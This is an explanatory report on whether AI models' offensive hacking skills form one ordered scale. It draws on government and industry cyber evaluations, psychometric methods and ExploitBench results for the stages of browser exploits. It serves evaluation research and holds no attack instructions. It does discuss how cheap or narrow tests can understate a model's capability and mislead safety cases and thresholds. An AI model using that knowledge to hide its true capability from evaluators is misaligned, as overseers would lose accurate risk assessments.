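# Do Offensive Cyber Skills in AI Models Form a Single Ordered Scale?

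## What it would mean for hacking skills to form a single scale

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into or misuse computer systems without the owner's permission. AI developers, independent testers and governments measure this ability in AI models and often report it as a level. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that models moved from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. Expert-level tasks are those that typically require ten or more years of human experience.

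Describing hacking skills in levels suggests that tasks can be ordered so that a model that passes a harder one also passes every easier one. Reconnaissance is usually placed near the bottom of the scale and a complete working attack near the top. Someone who accepts this ordering might conclude that a model that has built a working exploit can also do reconnaissance. That conclusion might be wrong in more than one way.

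### The parts of a cyber operation

Six parts come up again and again in published tests:

- Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target in order to plan what to do next.
- Finding a vulnerability means locating a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an attacker could misuse.
- Building a working exploit means turning that flaw into a result the attacker wants, up to arbitrary code execution, the point at which the attacker can run any chosen program on the target.
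- Moving through a network, or lateral movement, means getting from the first compromised machine to others.
- Evasion means carrying out a task without security monitoring noticing.
- Chaining means joining the parts, so that the result of one step makes the next step possible.

The boundaries between hacking skills are partly a matter of convention. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that divides operations into fifteen goals. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), in April 2026 it split the "Defense Evasion" goal into "Stealth", which is hiding one's actions, and "Defense Impairment", which is breaking security tools.

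*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a classification of skills from Irregular, a company that tests AI models, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Since April 2025, it has also treated recognising an already public flaw as a separate skill. Irregular notes that reconnaissance at the planning stage is entirely different from reconnaissance inside a network where the attacker already has a foothold. Reconnaissance is therefore a family of tasks, some easy and some hard, and whether it is easier than exploitation depends on which tasks are compared.

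### How testers measure these skills

Many published results come from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are self-contained security puzzles. The tester hides a "flag", an unguessable random string, in a target system, and the model passes if it retrieves the string, so no human has to judge the attempt. Irregular counts a run as a success if the flag appears in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text within a limited number of interactions.

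AISI sorts its 96 puzzle tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each task in such a suite is an item, which testers score as pass or fail, or by the share of attempts that pass.

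Exploit benchmarks start later in an operation and focus on one step, turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on one such benchmark, ExploitBench.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it uses ranges because even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The usual score is the number of steps a model completes.

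Realism was another motive for building cyber ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that CTFs lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. The early ranges fixed only some of these weaknesses, since they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off.

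Testers keep building harder tests because models solve the old ones. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported that the co-founder of one security firm said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. An item that every model passes or every model fails gives no information about how models or tasks rank. Only items that some models pass and others fail can show whether an order exists, and which items those are changes as models improve.

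A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a budget. AISI usually caps its puzzle tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) when it compares models over time, but allows up to 100 million on a range.

### Why a single scale is attractive

The most obvious benefit of a single scale is having one number to track. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI fitted a trend to these figures for leading models, and in February 2026 it estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Two later models beat the trend. AISI acknowledges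 that human completion time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, which struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

One number also makes comparison easy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, alongside those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI tested the same model and found that it matched Opus 4.6 on the puzzle tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI's summary, that the model trails the frontier by "4 to 7 months", covers both findings. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, so the difference may not mean much. Still, a reader who sees only a single level would not know that there were two results.

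A scale would also let evaluators run a few cheap, safe puzzles and infer how a model would do on expensive or dangerous tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes dangerous tests of this kind, run on current commercial software and hardware, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Irregular had to withhold the technical details because some of those flaws might still be unpatched.

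*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this kind of inference step by step. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template starts with the easiest scenarios in which a model could help an attacker. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model cannot help even there, another area of high concern is unlikely to exist. They then replace each scenario with proxy tasks that a developer can run, such as CTFs, and ask for evidence from experts or baseline experiments that the proxies are good ones. But the inference from easy scenarios to hard ones also assumes that the same scenarios are easiest for every model, which is one of the claims at issue here. Tests run on a small budget may also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive",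 according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Finally, a scale gives developers and governments a place to set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which they require new safeguards or restrict release. For instance, one way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A threshold is easiest to apply when everything dangerous lies on one side of it.

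### Three claims inside one picture

The idea that hacking skills form a ladder combines three claims. They are easy to confuse because all three hold in a tidy data set.

Common task order is the claim that the tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for every model. One dimension is the claim that a single underlying ability explains the pattern of passes and failures. The rising curve, or monotonicity, is the claim that the chance of passing a task never falls as ability rises. Any one of these claims can fail while the other two hold, as the invented pass rates below show.

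| Claim that fails | Model | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task order | Weak | 40% | 10% |
| | Strong | 60% | 90% |
| One dimension | Good at exploits, poor at evasion | 90% | 10% |
| | Poor at exploits, good at evasion | 70% | 30% |
| | Good at both | 90% | 30% |
| | Poor at both | 70% | 10% |
| Rising curve | Weak | 60% | 20% |
| | Middling | 80% | 50% |
| | Strong | 95% | 35% |

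In the example where common task order fails, suppose task A is a reconnaissance job in which luck plays a large part, and task B is an exploit that depends on understanding one idea. Ability helps a little with A and a great deal with B, so a weak model does better on A than on B, while a strong model does the reverse. A single ability still explains the difference between the models, and more of it always helps, but which task is harder depends on the model.

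A single dimension can fail to describe the models even when they all find the same task easier and more of either skill never hurts. Suppose A is an easy exploit task and B is a hard evasion task, and all four models do better on A than on B. The first model does better than the second on A but worse on B, so no single number can place the two. If both tasks depended on one ability, and more of it always helped, the model with more of it would do at least as well on both tasks.

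In the last example, models differ in a single ability, which we can take to be their standing on the rest of the test, and the tasks have a single order, since every model does better on A than on B. But the strong model does worse on B than the middling one, perhaps because models above a certain ability overthink the task or decline it more often. The example assumes that every model at that level of ability shows the same dip. If only some did, say because one developer had trained its models to refuse and another had not, refusal would be a second variable, and the single scale would fail because the models differed along more than one dimension.

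That last distinction is hard to draw in real data because one underlying variable can fit almost any table of results if the curves can bend in any direction. The claim of one dimension therefore has little content unless it also requires the curves to rise.

Even when all three claims hold, results will not be perfectly ordered, because passing is partly a matter of chance. If a model passes an easier task 80% of the time and a harder one 50% of the time, and the two outcomes are otherwise unrelated, it will fail the easier task and pass the harder one in 10% of paired attempts (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). One such reversal therefore does not refute a single scale. Formal tests of a scale compare the number of reversals with the number expected by chance.

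### Order in time and order of difficulty

None of the three claims concerns the order in which an attacker does things, although the best-known diagrams of a cyberattack look like ladders. The Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011, lists seven phases in the order they happen, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". By contrast, MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe ATT&CK's goals as "unordered", and a single intrusion may not include all of them.

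The steps of an attack don't necessarily get harder as it proceeds. The hardest step can come early, and copying a file at the very end may take one command if the attacker already holds an administrator's password.

There is some evidence of this from tests of one model, though it has long since been overtaken. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges and grouped the results by skill. The model succeeded 40% of the time on operational security, which means staying hidden and hard to trace, and which matters mainly in the later phases. It succeeded 11% of the time on reconnaissance, the first phase, and about 6% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities. If difficulty rose along the kill chain, the model should have done worse on operational security than on reconnaissance.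 Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security tasks may have depended less on long runs of perfectly typed commands. The groups may also have differed in how hard their particular tasks were, so the percentages do not show that hiding is easier than reconnaissance in general.

This confusion is especially easy to make with cyber ranges, because their steps come in sequence. A model that cannot get past step 7 never attempts the steps that depend on it. Its results will therefore look perfectly ordered, with every step passed up to that point and none after, however hard the later steps are. AISI faced this problem with Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI did not conclude that it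 was bad at industrial attacks. A later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Evidence on the three claims comes from cyber ranges, tests that divide one exploit into stages, and human difficulty ratings. Researchers have also fitted statistical scales across many tasks and compared results between model versions and between test conditions.

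## How psychometrics tests for a single ordered scale

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes that nobody can observe directly. Since the 1940s, researchers in the field have studied how to tell from a table of passes and failures whether a set of tasks forms a single ordered scale. They built their methods for school tests and opinion surveys, where hundreds of people answer the same questions. Evaluations of AI models usually have far fewer test-takers.

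The rest of this section uses the invented table below, which has eight models and four tasks. "Crash" means making a program fail, a stage short of controlling it. A model can attempt any task without having passed the others.

| Model | Reconnaissance | Crash | Exploit | Network chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
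| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Models that pass | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | |

Seven of the eight models fit a single ordered scale. Model 5 does not, because it completes the network chain but fails the exploit, even though more models pass the exploit than complete the chain.

### Guttman's cumulative scale

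Louis Guttman, a sociologist, described the strictest kind of ladder in 1944. On a perfect Guttman scale, a test-taker's total score is enough to reproduce its whole row. A model with a total of 2 must have passed reconnaissance and crash, because those are the two easiest tasks. Real data contain exceptions, so Guttman measured how closely the totals reproduce the table:

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ number of responses)

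To calculate the coefficient, a tester sorts the tasks by how many models pass them, writes down the row that each model's total predicts, and counts the cells that differ from the actual row. Model 5 has a total of 3, which predicts 1110, but its actual row is 1101, which differs in two cells. These are the only differences in the table's 32 cells, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/32 = 0.94, which meets the usual standard of 0.90.

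Researchers have counted errors in different ways. According to Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, Guttman himself rearranged the rows and columns to minimize the number of errors. Changing one cell in Model 5's row would make it either 1100 or 1111, so by this method the table has one error and a coefficient of 0.97.

The 0.90 standard is also less demanding than it looks, because guessing alone can give a high score. Suppose someone knew only how many models passed each task, not any model's total, and guessed the more common result on each task for every model. They would be right about 7 of the 8 models on reconnaissance, 6 on crash, 5 on the exploit and 6 on the network chain. That is 24 of the 32 cells, or 0.75. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching example from California State University, Northridge, corrects for this by dividing the improvement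 over guessing by the largest improvement possible. For the invented table, that is 0.1875 out of 0.25, or 75%.

Very easy and very hard tasks make results easier to guess. If 19 of 20 models pass a task, guessing "pass" is right 95% of the time. A test suite of mostly such tasks can therefore exceed 0.90 almost regardless of the results on its other tasks. Keeping old cyber tasks that nearly every model now solves will make the scale look better.

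Linacre simulated data that fitted a single scale perfectly, apart from chance. The coefficient hardly depended on the number of tasks or test-takers, but did depend on how widely the tasks and test-takers were spread. It reached 0.90 only when the test-takers were widely spread. He concluded that coefficients of this kind are of little use for checking data quality.

Reproducibility tests common task order, one dimension and the rising curve together. It also tests the assumption that chance plays no part in whether a test-taker passes a task, which nobody believes about AI models. A low coefficient doesn't show which of these assumptions failed.

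### Comparing reversals with chance

The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a better comparison in the 1940s, and the Dutch political scientist Rob Mokken built a method around it in 1971. It counts Guttman errors pair by pair. A Guttman error is a case in which a model passes the harder task of a pair and fails the easier one. The scalability coefficient H compares the number of these errors with the number expected if the two tasks were unrelated:

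H = 1 − (observed errors ÷ expected errors)

H is 1 when there are no reversals, 0 when there are as many as unrelated tasks would produce, and negative when there are more.

The expected number comes from the pass counts. Five of the eight models fail the exploit, and two pass the network chain. If the two tasks were unrelated, the expected number of models that fail the exploit but pass the network chain would be 5 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The following table shows the results of the same calculation for every pair of tasks.

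| Easier task | Harder task | Expected errors | Observed errors | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Crash | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | Exploit | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | Network chain | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Crash | Exploit | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Crash | Network chain | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit | Network chain | 1.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| All pairs | | 3.875 | 1 | 0.74 |

*An Instructional Module on Mokken Scale Analysis* (Wind, 2017) gives the usual cut-offs. A scale is strong if H is at least 0.5, medium if H is 0.4 to 0.5, and weak if H is 0.3 to 0.4. The invented tasks have an H of 0.74, so they form a strong scale.

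They also pass a more detailed check. *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) gives Mokken's definition of a scale, which requires every pair of tasks to have a positive H and each task to reach a chosen minimum, usually 0.3, across all its pairs. The exploit scores 0.58 and the network chain 0.50, so a tester following the standard procedure would not find a problem.

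But H for the pair of the exploit and the network chain is only 0.20. The overall H is higher because the pairs that include reconnaissance or crash contribute 2.625 of the 3.875 expected errors and none of the observed ones. Those pairs show that weak models fail hard tasks, which was already expected. Capability thresholds usually sit near the top of the scale, where the relevant pair is the exploit and the network chain.

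If the two tasks were completely unrelated, with the pass counts in the table, one reversal or none would still occur 64% of the time, so an H of 0.20 is almost no evidence that the tasks are ordered. It is also little evidence against an order, because only two models passed the network chain, and H for the pair would have been 1 if model 5 had failed it.

Combining tasks with similar pass rates would hide the problem. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills*, which used Guttman scales to study the order in which infants acquire social skills, combined tasks whose pass rates did not differ significantly and counted a pass on either task as a pass on the combined stage. Under that rule, the exploit and the network chain, with three passes and two, could be combined, and the invented table would become a perfect Guttman scale with three stages. This may be reasonable for estimating roughly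 how far a child has developed, but it would be a mistake when deciding which safeguards a model needs, because models 5 and 6 would look identical.

H also depends on which models are in the sample. Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen, in *The Mokken Scale*, objected that two data sets can fit a single scale equally well, yet one can have a high H and the other a low H. Suppose every model has the pass rates from the first section, 80% on an easier task and 50% on a harder one. Reversals are then exactly as common as they would be if the tasks were unrelated, so H is 0. Now replace half of the models with much weaker ones, which pass the two tasks 20% and 6% of the time. H rises to 0.47, which counts as a medium scale, although the tasks are the same. An H calculated over several years of AI models will tend to be higher than one calculated over the current leading models, because the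 older models are much weaker.

A test can have an acceptable H and still measure more than one dimension. Sijtsma and van der Ark analysed a 14-question personality questionnaire completed by 541 heart patients. The overall H was 0.36, above the usual minimum, but two pairs of questions had negative values. The questions formed two separate scales, one for negative emotions and one for social inhibition, with H values of 0.55 and 0.52. A cyber suite that mixed exploit and evasion tasks could likewise have an acceptable overall H but contain two separate scales.

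A high H does not establish common task order either. *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by* (Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark, 2011) constructs two pairs of tasks, both with an H of 0.40. In one pair, the same task is harder at every level of ability, while in the other, the order switches partway up the ability range. H measures how precisely total scores rank the test-takers. A negative H is evidence against the combination of one dimension and a rising curve, but a positive H does not settle any of the three claims.

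### Checking the curves

Testers check separately whether the curve rises. They pick one task and rank the test-takers by their total score on all the others, called the rest score, so that the chosen task doesn't count as evidence about itself. They then group test-takers with similar rest scores and compare the groups' pass rates on the chosen task. If the curve never falls, no group should do significantly worse than the group below it.

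Van Schuur (2003), in *Mokken Scale Analysis*, applied this check to a survey in which 1,019 Dutch people answered nine questions about religious belief, including whether they believed in reincarnation. Among people who said yes to none of the other questions, 7% believed in it. The share rose steadily to 98% in the second-highest group, then fell to 93% among people who said yes to all the others. The fall was statistically significant at the 5% level. A task that the most capable AI models tend to decline would produce the same kind of curve, with the drop at the top, where a rising average is least useful for detecting it.

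This check assumes one dimension because it uses the rest score as a measure of ability. If the other tasks measured two abilities, mixing them could produce a falling curve.

Common task order is a stricter requirement because the curves of any two tasks must never cross. To check this, the tester again groups test-takers by rest score, this time leaving both tasks out of the score, and looks for a group in which the tasks' usual order reverses. Mokken's first model assumes one dimension and rising curves but allows the curves to cross. His second model adds the condition that they do not cross.

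People want to infer from an AI's place on a ladder which tasks it can do, and only the second model supports that inference. Under the first, a higher score indicates only more ability. Under the second, as Sijtsma and van der Ark explain, a test-taker with a higher score can be expected to pass the same tasks as one with a lower score, and harder ones as well. Someone who assumes that an AI can do reconnaissance because it can build an exploit is relying on the second model.

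Real data often fail the stricter test. In the personality questionnaire, 10 of the 14 questions showed signs of crossing curves. Researchers also often skip the test. Sijtsma and van der Ark looked at 91 recent papers that used Mokken's methods and found that 97% reported H or a related coefficient, 32% reported a check for falling curves, and 22% reported a check for a common order.

Ranking tasks by average pass rate cannot replace the check because, as Sijtsma and colleagues point out, an order that holds for a group need not hold for each of its members. More models may pass a reconnaissance task than an exploit task even if some models find the exploit task easier.

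For the exploit and the network chain in the invented table, the rest score comes from reconnaissance and crash. Six of the eight models passed both, so they form one group. Within it, three models passed the exploit and two passed the network chain. No model outside this group passed either task, so the check cannot find a crossing even if one exists. To test the order of the hardest tasks, a tester needs other tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart.

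Sample size is also a problem. Wind reports that the standard software for these checks puts at least 50 test-takers in each group, far more than a comparison of a dozen AI models can supply. A pupil who sees the same question twice may remember it, but an AI tester can give a model the same task many times from a fresh start. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends using repeated attempts to estimate each model's chance of passing. The tester can then compare less noisy curves. However, repetition does not make the sample of models more varied. A thousand runs of model 5 would show that it reliably fails the exploit and completes the chain, but not how many other models are like it.

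### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The methods so far use only the order of scores. Item response theory more often specifies the shape of the curve. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest version in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

P(pass) = exp(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards 0% as ability decreases. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of passing equals θ − δ, where the odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing.

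In the Rasch model, every task has the same curve, shifted left or right by its difficulty, so the curves cannot cross. The model thus assumes all three claims. A tester can examine them by checking how well the model fits the results, but the ability scores are not evidence that a single ability exists, because the software produces them whether or not the assumptions hold.

The formula implies that if one model's odds of passing are three times another's on one task, they must be three times the other's on every task. In the first section's example of a failed common task order, the weak model passed task A 40% of the time and the strong model 60%, while on task B they passed 10% and 90% of the time. The strong model's odds were 2.25 times the weak model's on A and 81 times on B, so the Rasch model cannot fit these pass rates with any choice of abilities and difficulties.

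The two-parameter model, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum introduced in the 1960s, can fit them. It gives each task its own slope a, known as its discrimination:

P(pass) = exp(a(θ − δ)) ÷ (1 + exp(a(θ − δ)))

The higher a task's slope, the more sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The example fits exactly if A and B have the same difficulty and B's slope is about 5.4 times A's. The statistical model still assumes one dimension and, if the slopes are positive, rising curves. It gives up common task order because any two curves with different slopes cross somewhere, though a crossing far above or below the ability of every real model has no practical effect.

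Comparing the fit of the two models is therefore a stricter test than checking whether tasks keep a common order. Tasks can keep the same order across the whole range of real AI models and still have slopes different enough for the Rasch model to fail. The Rasch model can also fail because the true curve has a different shape from the one in the formula. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests separating these explanations by keeping the difference θ − δ and estimating the curve from the data, requiring only that it rise. If the results then fit, the Rasch model failed because its curve had the wrong shape. If they still don't fit, the tasks do not share a single scale with a common unit, although the AI models may still rank in the same order on every task.

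The choice between the two formulas also affects what a total score means. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, a total score contains all the information about a model's ability only if the Rasch model holds. Under the two-parameter model, it also matters which tasks a model passed, because a pass on a task with a high slope should count for more. Models 5, 6 and 7 in the invented table all score 3, so under the Rasch model they have the same ability, and the difference between completing a network chain and building an exploit is treated as noise.

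Four tasks are too few to settle the matter. Van Schuur advises using the Rasch model mainly with more than about 20 items.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis, which the psychologist Charles Spearman began in 1904, is another way to test for a single dimension. A researcher calculates how strongly the scores on each pair of tasks correlate across test-takers, then looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations. If one factor accounts for most of what the tasks have in common, the results support one dimension. If exploit tasks correlate with one another and evasion tasks do too, but the two groups hardly correlate with each other, the results suggest at least two dimensions.

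The standard method assumes that scores rise linearly with each factor. It does not test whether tasks fall in the same order of difficulty for every model, because correlations do not depend on each task's average score.

That makes factor analysis an awkward tool for pass-or-fail results. Van Schuur built a data set of 100 imaginary people answering six questions about politics. Between 45% and 50% said yes to each of the three questions about voting, and between 2% and 10% said yes to each of the three about party activities, such as running for office. He arranged the answers as a perfect Guttman scale, so everyone who took part in a rarer activity also took part in every more common one. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, still produced two dimensions, one for the voting questions and one for the party questions.

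This happens because two pass-or-fail tasks cannot correlate strongly unless their pass rates are similar. In the invented table, reconnaissance and the network chain are perfectly ordered (H = 1), but their correlation is only 0.22. That is close to the 0.15 correlation between the exploit and the network chain, which are nearly unrelated (H = 0.20). An analysis of cyber results could easily produce "basic skills" and "advanced skills" factors that reflect only difficulty.

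Defenders of factor analysis can respond by using tetrachoric correlations, which treat each pass or fail as a continuous score cut at a threshold and estimate how strongly the continuous scores would correlate. Van Schuur cites a textbook's warning that this correction relies on strong assumptions about the scores' distribution and becomes very large for tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails. Scoring each task by the share of attempts that a model passes also helps, although tasks with pass rates near 0% or 100% cause the same problem.

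Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing. In Van Schuur's example, alpha was 0.84 for all six questions and rose to 0.98 when he removed the three hardest. A tester who used alpha to choose which tasks to drop from a cyber suite could therefore discard the hard tasks that a capability threshold depends on.

### When one stage requires another

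All item response theory models, including Mokken's, also assume local independence, which means that among test-takers of equal ability, the result on one task gives no information about the result on another. Results on different tasks then correlate only because test-takers differ in ability. When local independence fails, the tasks are called locally dependent. *Accounting for Local Dependence with the Rasch Model* deals with the kind of dependence in which the response to one item affects the response to a later one.

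Cyber ranges have this kind of dependence built in (see the first section). Suppose an attack has four stages, each requiring the one before, and the stages call on four unrelated skills, each of which half of all models have. On average, out of 16 models, 8 would complete no stages, 4 would complete one, 2 would complete two, 1 would complete three and 1 would complete all four. If the tester records every unattempted stage as a failure, the only possible rows are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. Reproducibility is then 1, and H is 1 for every pair, even though there is no common ability and all four stages are equally hard.

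A cumulative pattern is evidence of a scale only if the results could have put the tasks in some other order. The models in the invented table therefore had to be able to attempt each task separately. For a staged attack, a tester can arrange this by starting the model partway through, with the earlier stages already complete.

Where that is not possible, the tester can at least avoid counting unattempted stages as failures. In one model that Verhelst and Verstralen (2008) discuss in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, a test-taker receives the next step only after solving the previous one, and each step has its own Rasch curve. The difficulty of a step is then estimated from the responses of the people who reached it.

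Another approach, the partial credit model, is a common method for scoring problems in steps. Verhelst and Verstralen use a three-step arithmetic problem to show how badly it can go wrong. The problem has two versions that differ only in the third step, which is a square root in one and an integral that almost no pupil can solve in the other. Among pupils of a given ability, 90% complete the first step and 45% complete the second in both versions, so 45% stop after the first. Another 15% stop after the second step if the third is the square root, and nearly 45% do if it is the integral. The partial credit model compares the number of people who score exactly 2 with the number who score exactly 1. That ratio is 15 to 45 in the first version and nearly 45 to 45 in the second, so the second step appears to have become easier although it hasn't changed. The number of AI models that stop at each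 stage of an attack is misleading in the same way, because it depends on what comes next.

Looking only at models that reached a stage also introduces selection bias, because those models passed every earlier stage. If only two models reach the last stage and both complete it, the stage may be easy, or those two models may be unusually good at it.

A safer way to handle the dependence is to treat the whole attack as one item, scored by the number of stages completed. Verhelst and Verstralen prove that the partial credit model can account for even complicated dependence within a bundle of stages scored this way, provided that different bundles are independent of one another. But a 32-step attack then counts as only one item, so a tester with two simulated networks has only two items to establish a scale with.

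Weaker kinds of dependence are harder to see. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that questions can share a reading passage or a prompt template, which links their results for reasons unrelated to ability. Cyber tasks that run in the same harness could have the same problem. If a model cannot use a tool, it may fail every task that needs it, and the tasks will look more closely related than they are.

### From the tested models to the next one

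Without model 5, the other seven models in the invented table fit a single ordered scale perfectly. Reproducibility and every H equal 1, no curve falls, and no two curves cross. Someone who ran the tests on only those seven models could conclude that any model able to complete a network chain can also build an exploit. If model 5 were the next model released, that conclusion would be wrong about it.

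The inference from network chain to exploit could be tested on only one of the seven models, model 8, because no other model completed the chain. The other six would have fitted the ladder whether or not the two skills went together, so their fit does not support the inference. This problem is common at the top of a scale, where few models pass any item and mistakes do the most harm.

Adding models from the same developer can make a sample larger without making it much more informative, because those models often share training data and methods. Ten of them might all have learned exploits before network attacks, while a model with a different training history could learn the two in the opposite order. Psychometricians look for such differences by testing whether people of equal overall ability but from different groups have different chances of passing the same item. Sijtsma and van der Ark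 recommend repeating the whole analysis in each important subgroup, because a set of items can form a scale in one population and not in another.

Developmental psychologists have tested case by case whether an order of skills found in one group holds in another. After researchers had found an order of early social skills in typically developing infants and autistic children, *The development of early social cognitive skills in neurogenetic syndromes* tested whether children with three genetic syndromes acquired the skills in the same order. The AI equivalent would be to test the order of offensive cyber skills again for each new family of models, and perhaps after any large change in training.

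Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a failed test applies only to the tasks and models in the data, and that another set of models might pass. The same limit applies to a successful test. Researchers have to measure how well item response models predict the results of AI systems outside the original sample, and the answer can differ between sets of tasks.

The choice of tasks can also make a scale look more general than it is. A tester who keeps deleting tasks that don't fit can eventually extract a scale from pure noise. Some deletions are justified, though, because the task is faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a project that used violations of the Rasch model to look for faulty questions in nine AI benchmarks. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, for reasons such as wrong answer keys. A reversal in a cyber test might likewise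 come from a broken task. A deletion is easier to defend if the tester can identify a fault in the task itself, and if the remaining tasks still form a scale when new models attempt them.

Even a scale that still fits when new models are added may measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark whose questions came from public websites. Its results could fit a single scale perfectly because models differ in how much of the material they have memorised. Cyber puzzles with published solutions carry the same risk. A tester would need unpublished tasks to check whether the models keep the same order.

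## Evidence from the stages of building one exploit

Many exploit benchmarks count a task as solved when the model crashes the target program, which is far short of taking the program over. To measure how far models get between those two points, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploit development into 16 checks in five tiers, which it calls a ladder. Lee and Brumley also write that each step demands different reasoning and different technical skill. If so, a single ability may not explain how far each model gets.

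### How ExploitBench works

All the tasks concern V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Google Chrome and several other browsers. Lee and Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University, collected 41 V8 bugs that already had a fix. For each bug, they gave the model the vulnerable source code, a short description and the fix, but no example exploit.

Nine models attempted every bug three times in the same harness, with a limit of 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool.

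V8 keeps a web page's data in an isolated region of memory, called the sandbox, to limit the damage a bug can do to the rest of the browser. Two of the five tiers depend on whether the model has reached memory inside or outside the sandbox.

| Tier, from lowest to highest | What the model has to do | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code | Run the part of the engine that the fix changed | 2 |
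| Triggering the bug | Make the vulnerable version misbehave where the fixed one does not, for example by crashing | 3 |
| Inside the sandbox | Gain controlled access to the walled-off memory | 4 |
| Beyond the sandbox | Gain access to, or information about, the program's other memory | 5 |
| Full control | Redirect the program, and finally achieve arbitrary code execution | 2 |

The next table shows on how many of the 41 bugs each model reached each tier. A model reached a tier on a bug if it passed at least one of that tier's checks in any of its three attempts.

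| Model | Reaching the code | Triggering the bug | Inside the sandbox | Beyond the sandbox | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
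| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model's count rises from one tier to the next. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on all 18 of its bugs in the top tier. GPT-5.5 redirected the program on one bug but did not run its own code, which it managed only when using OpenAI's coding tool.

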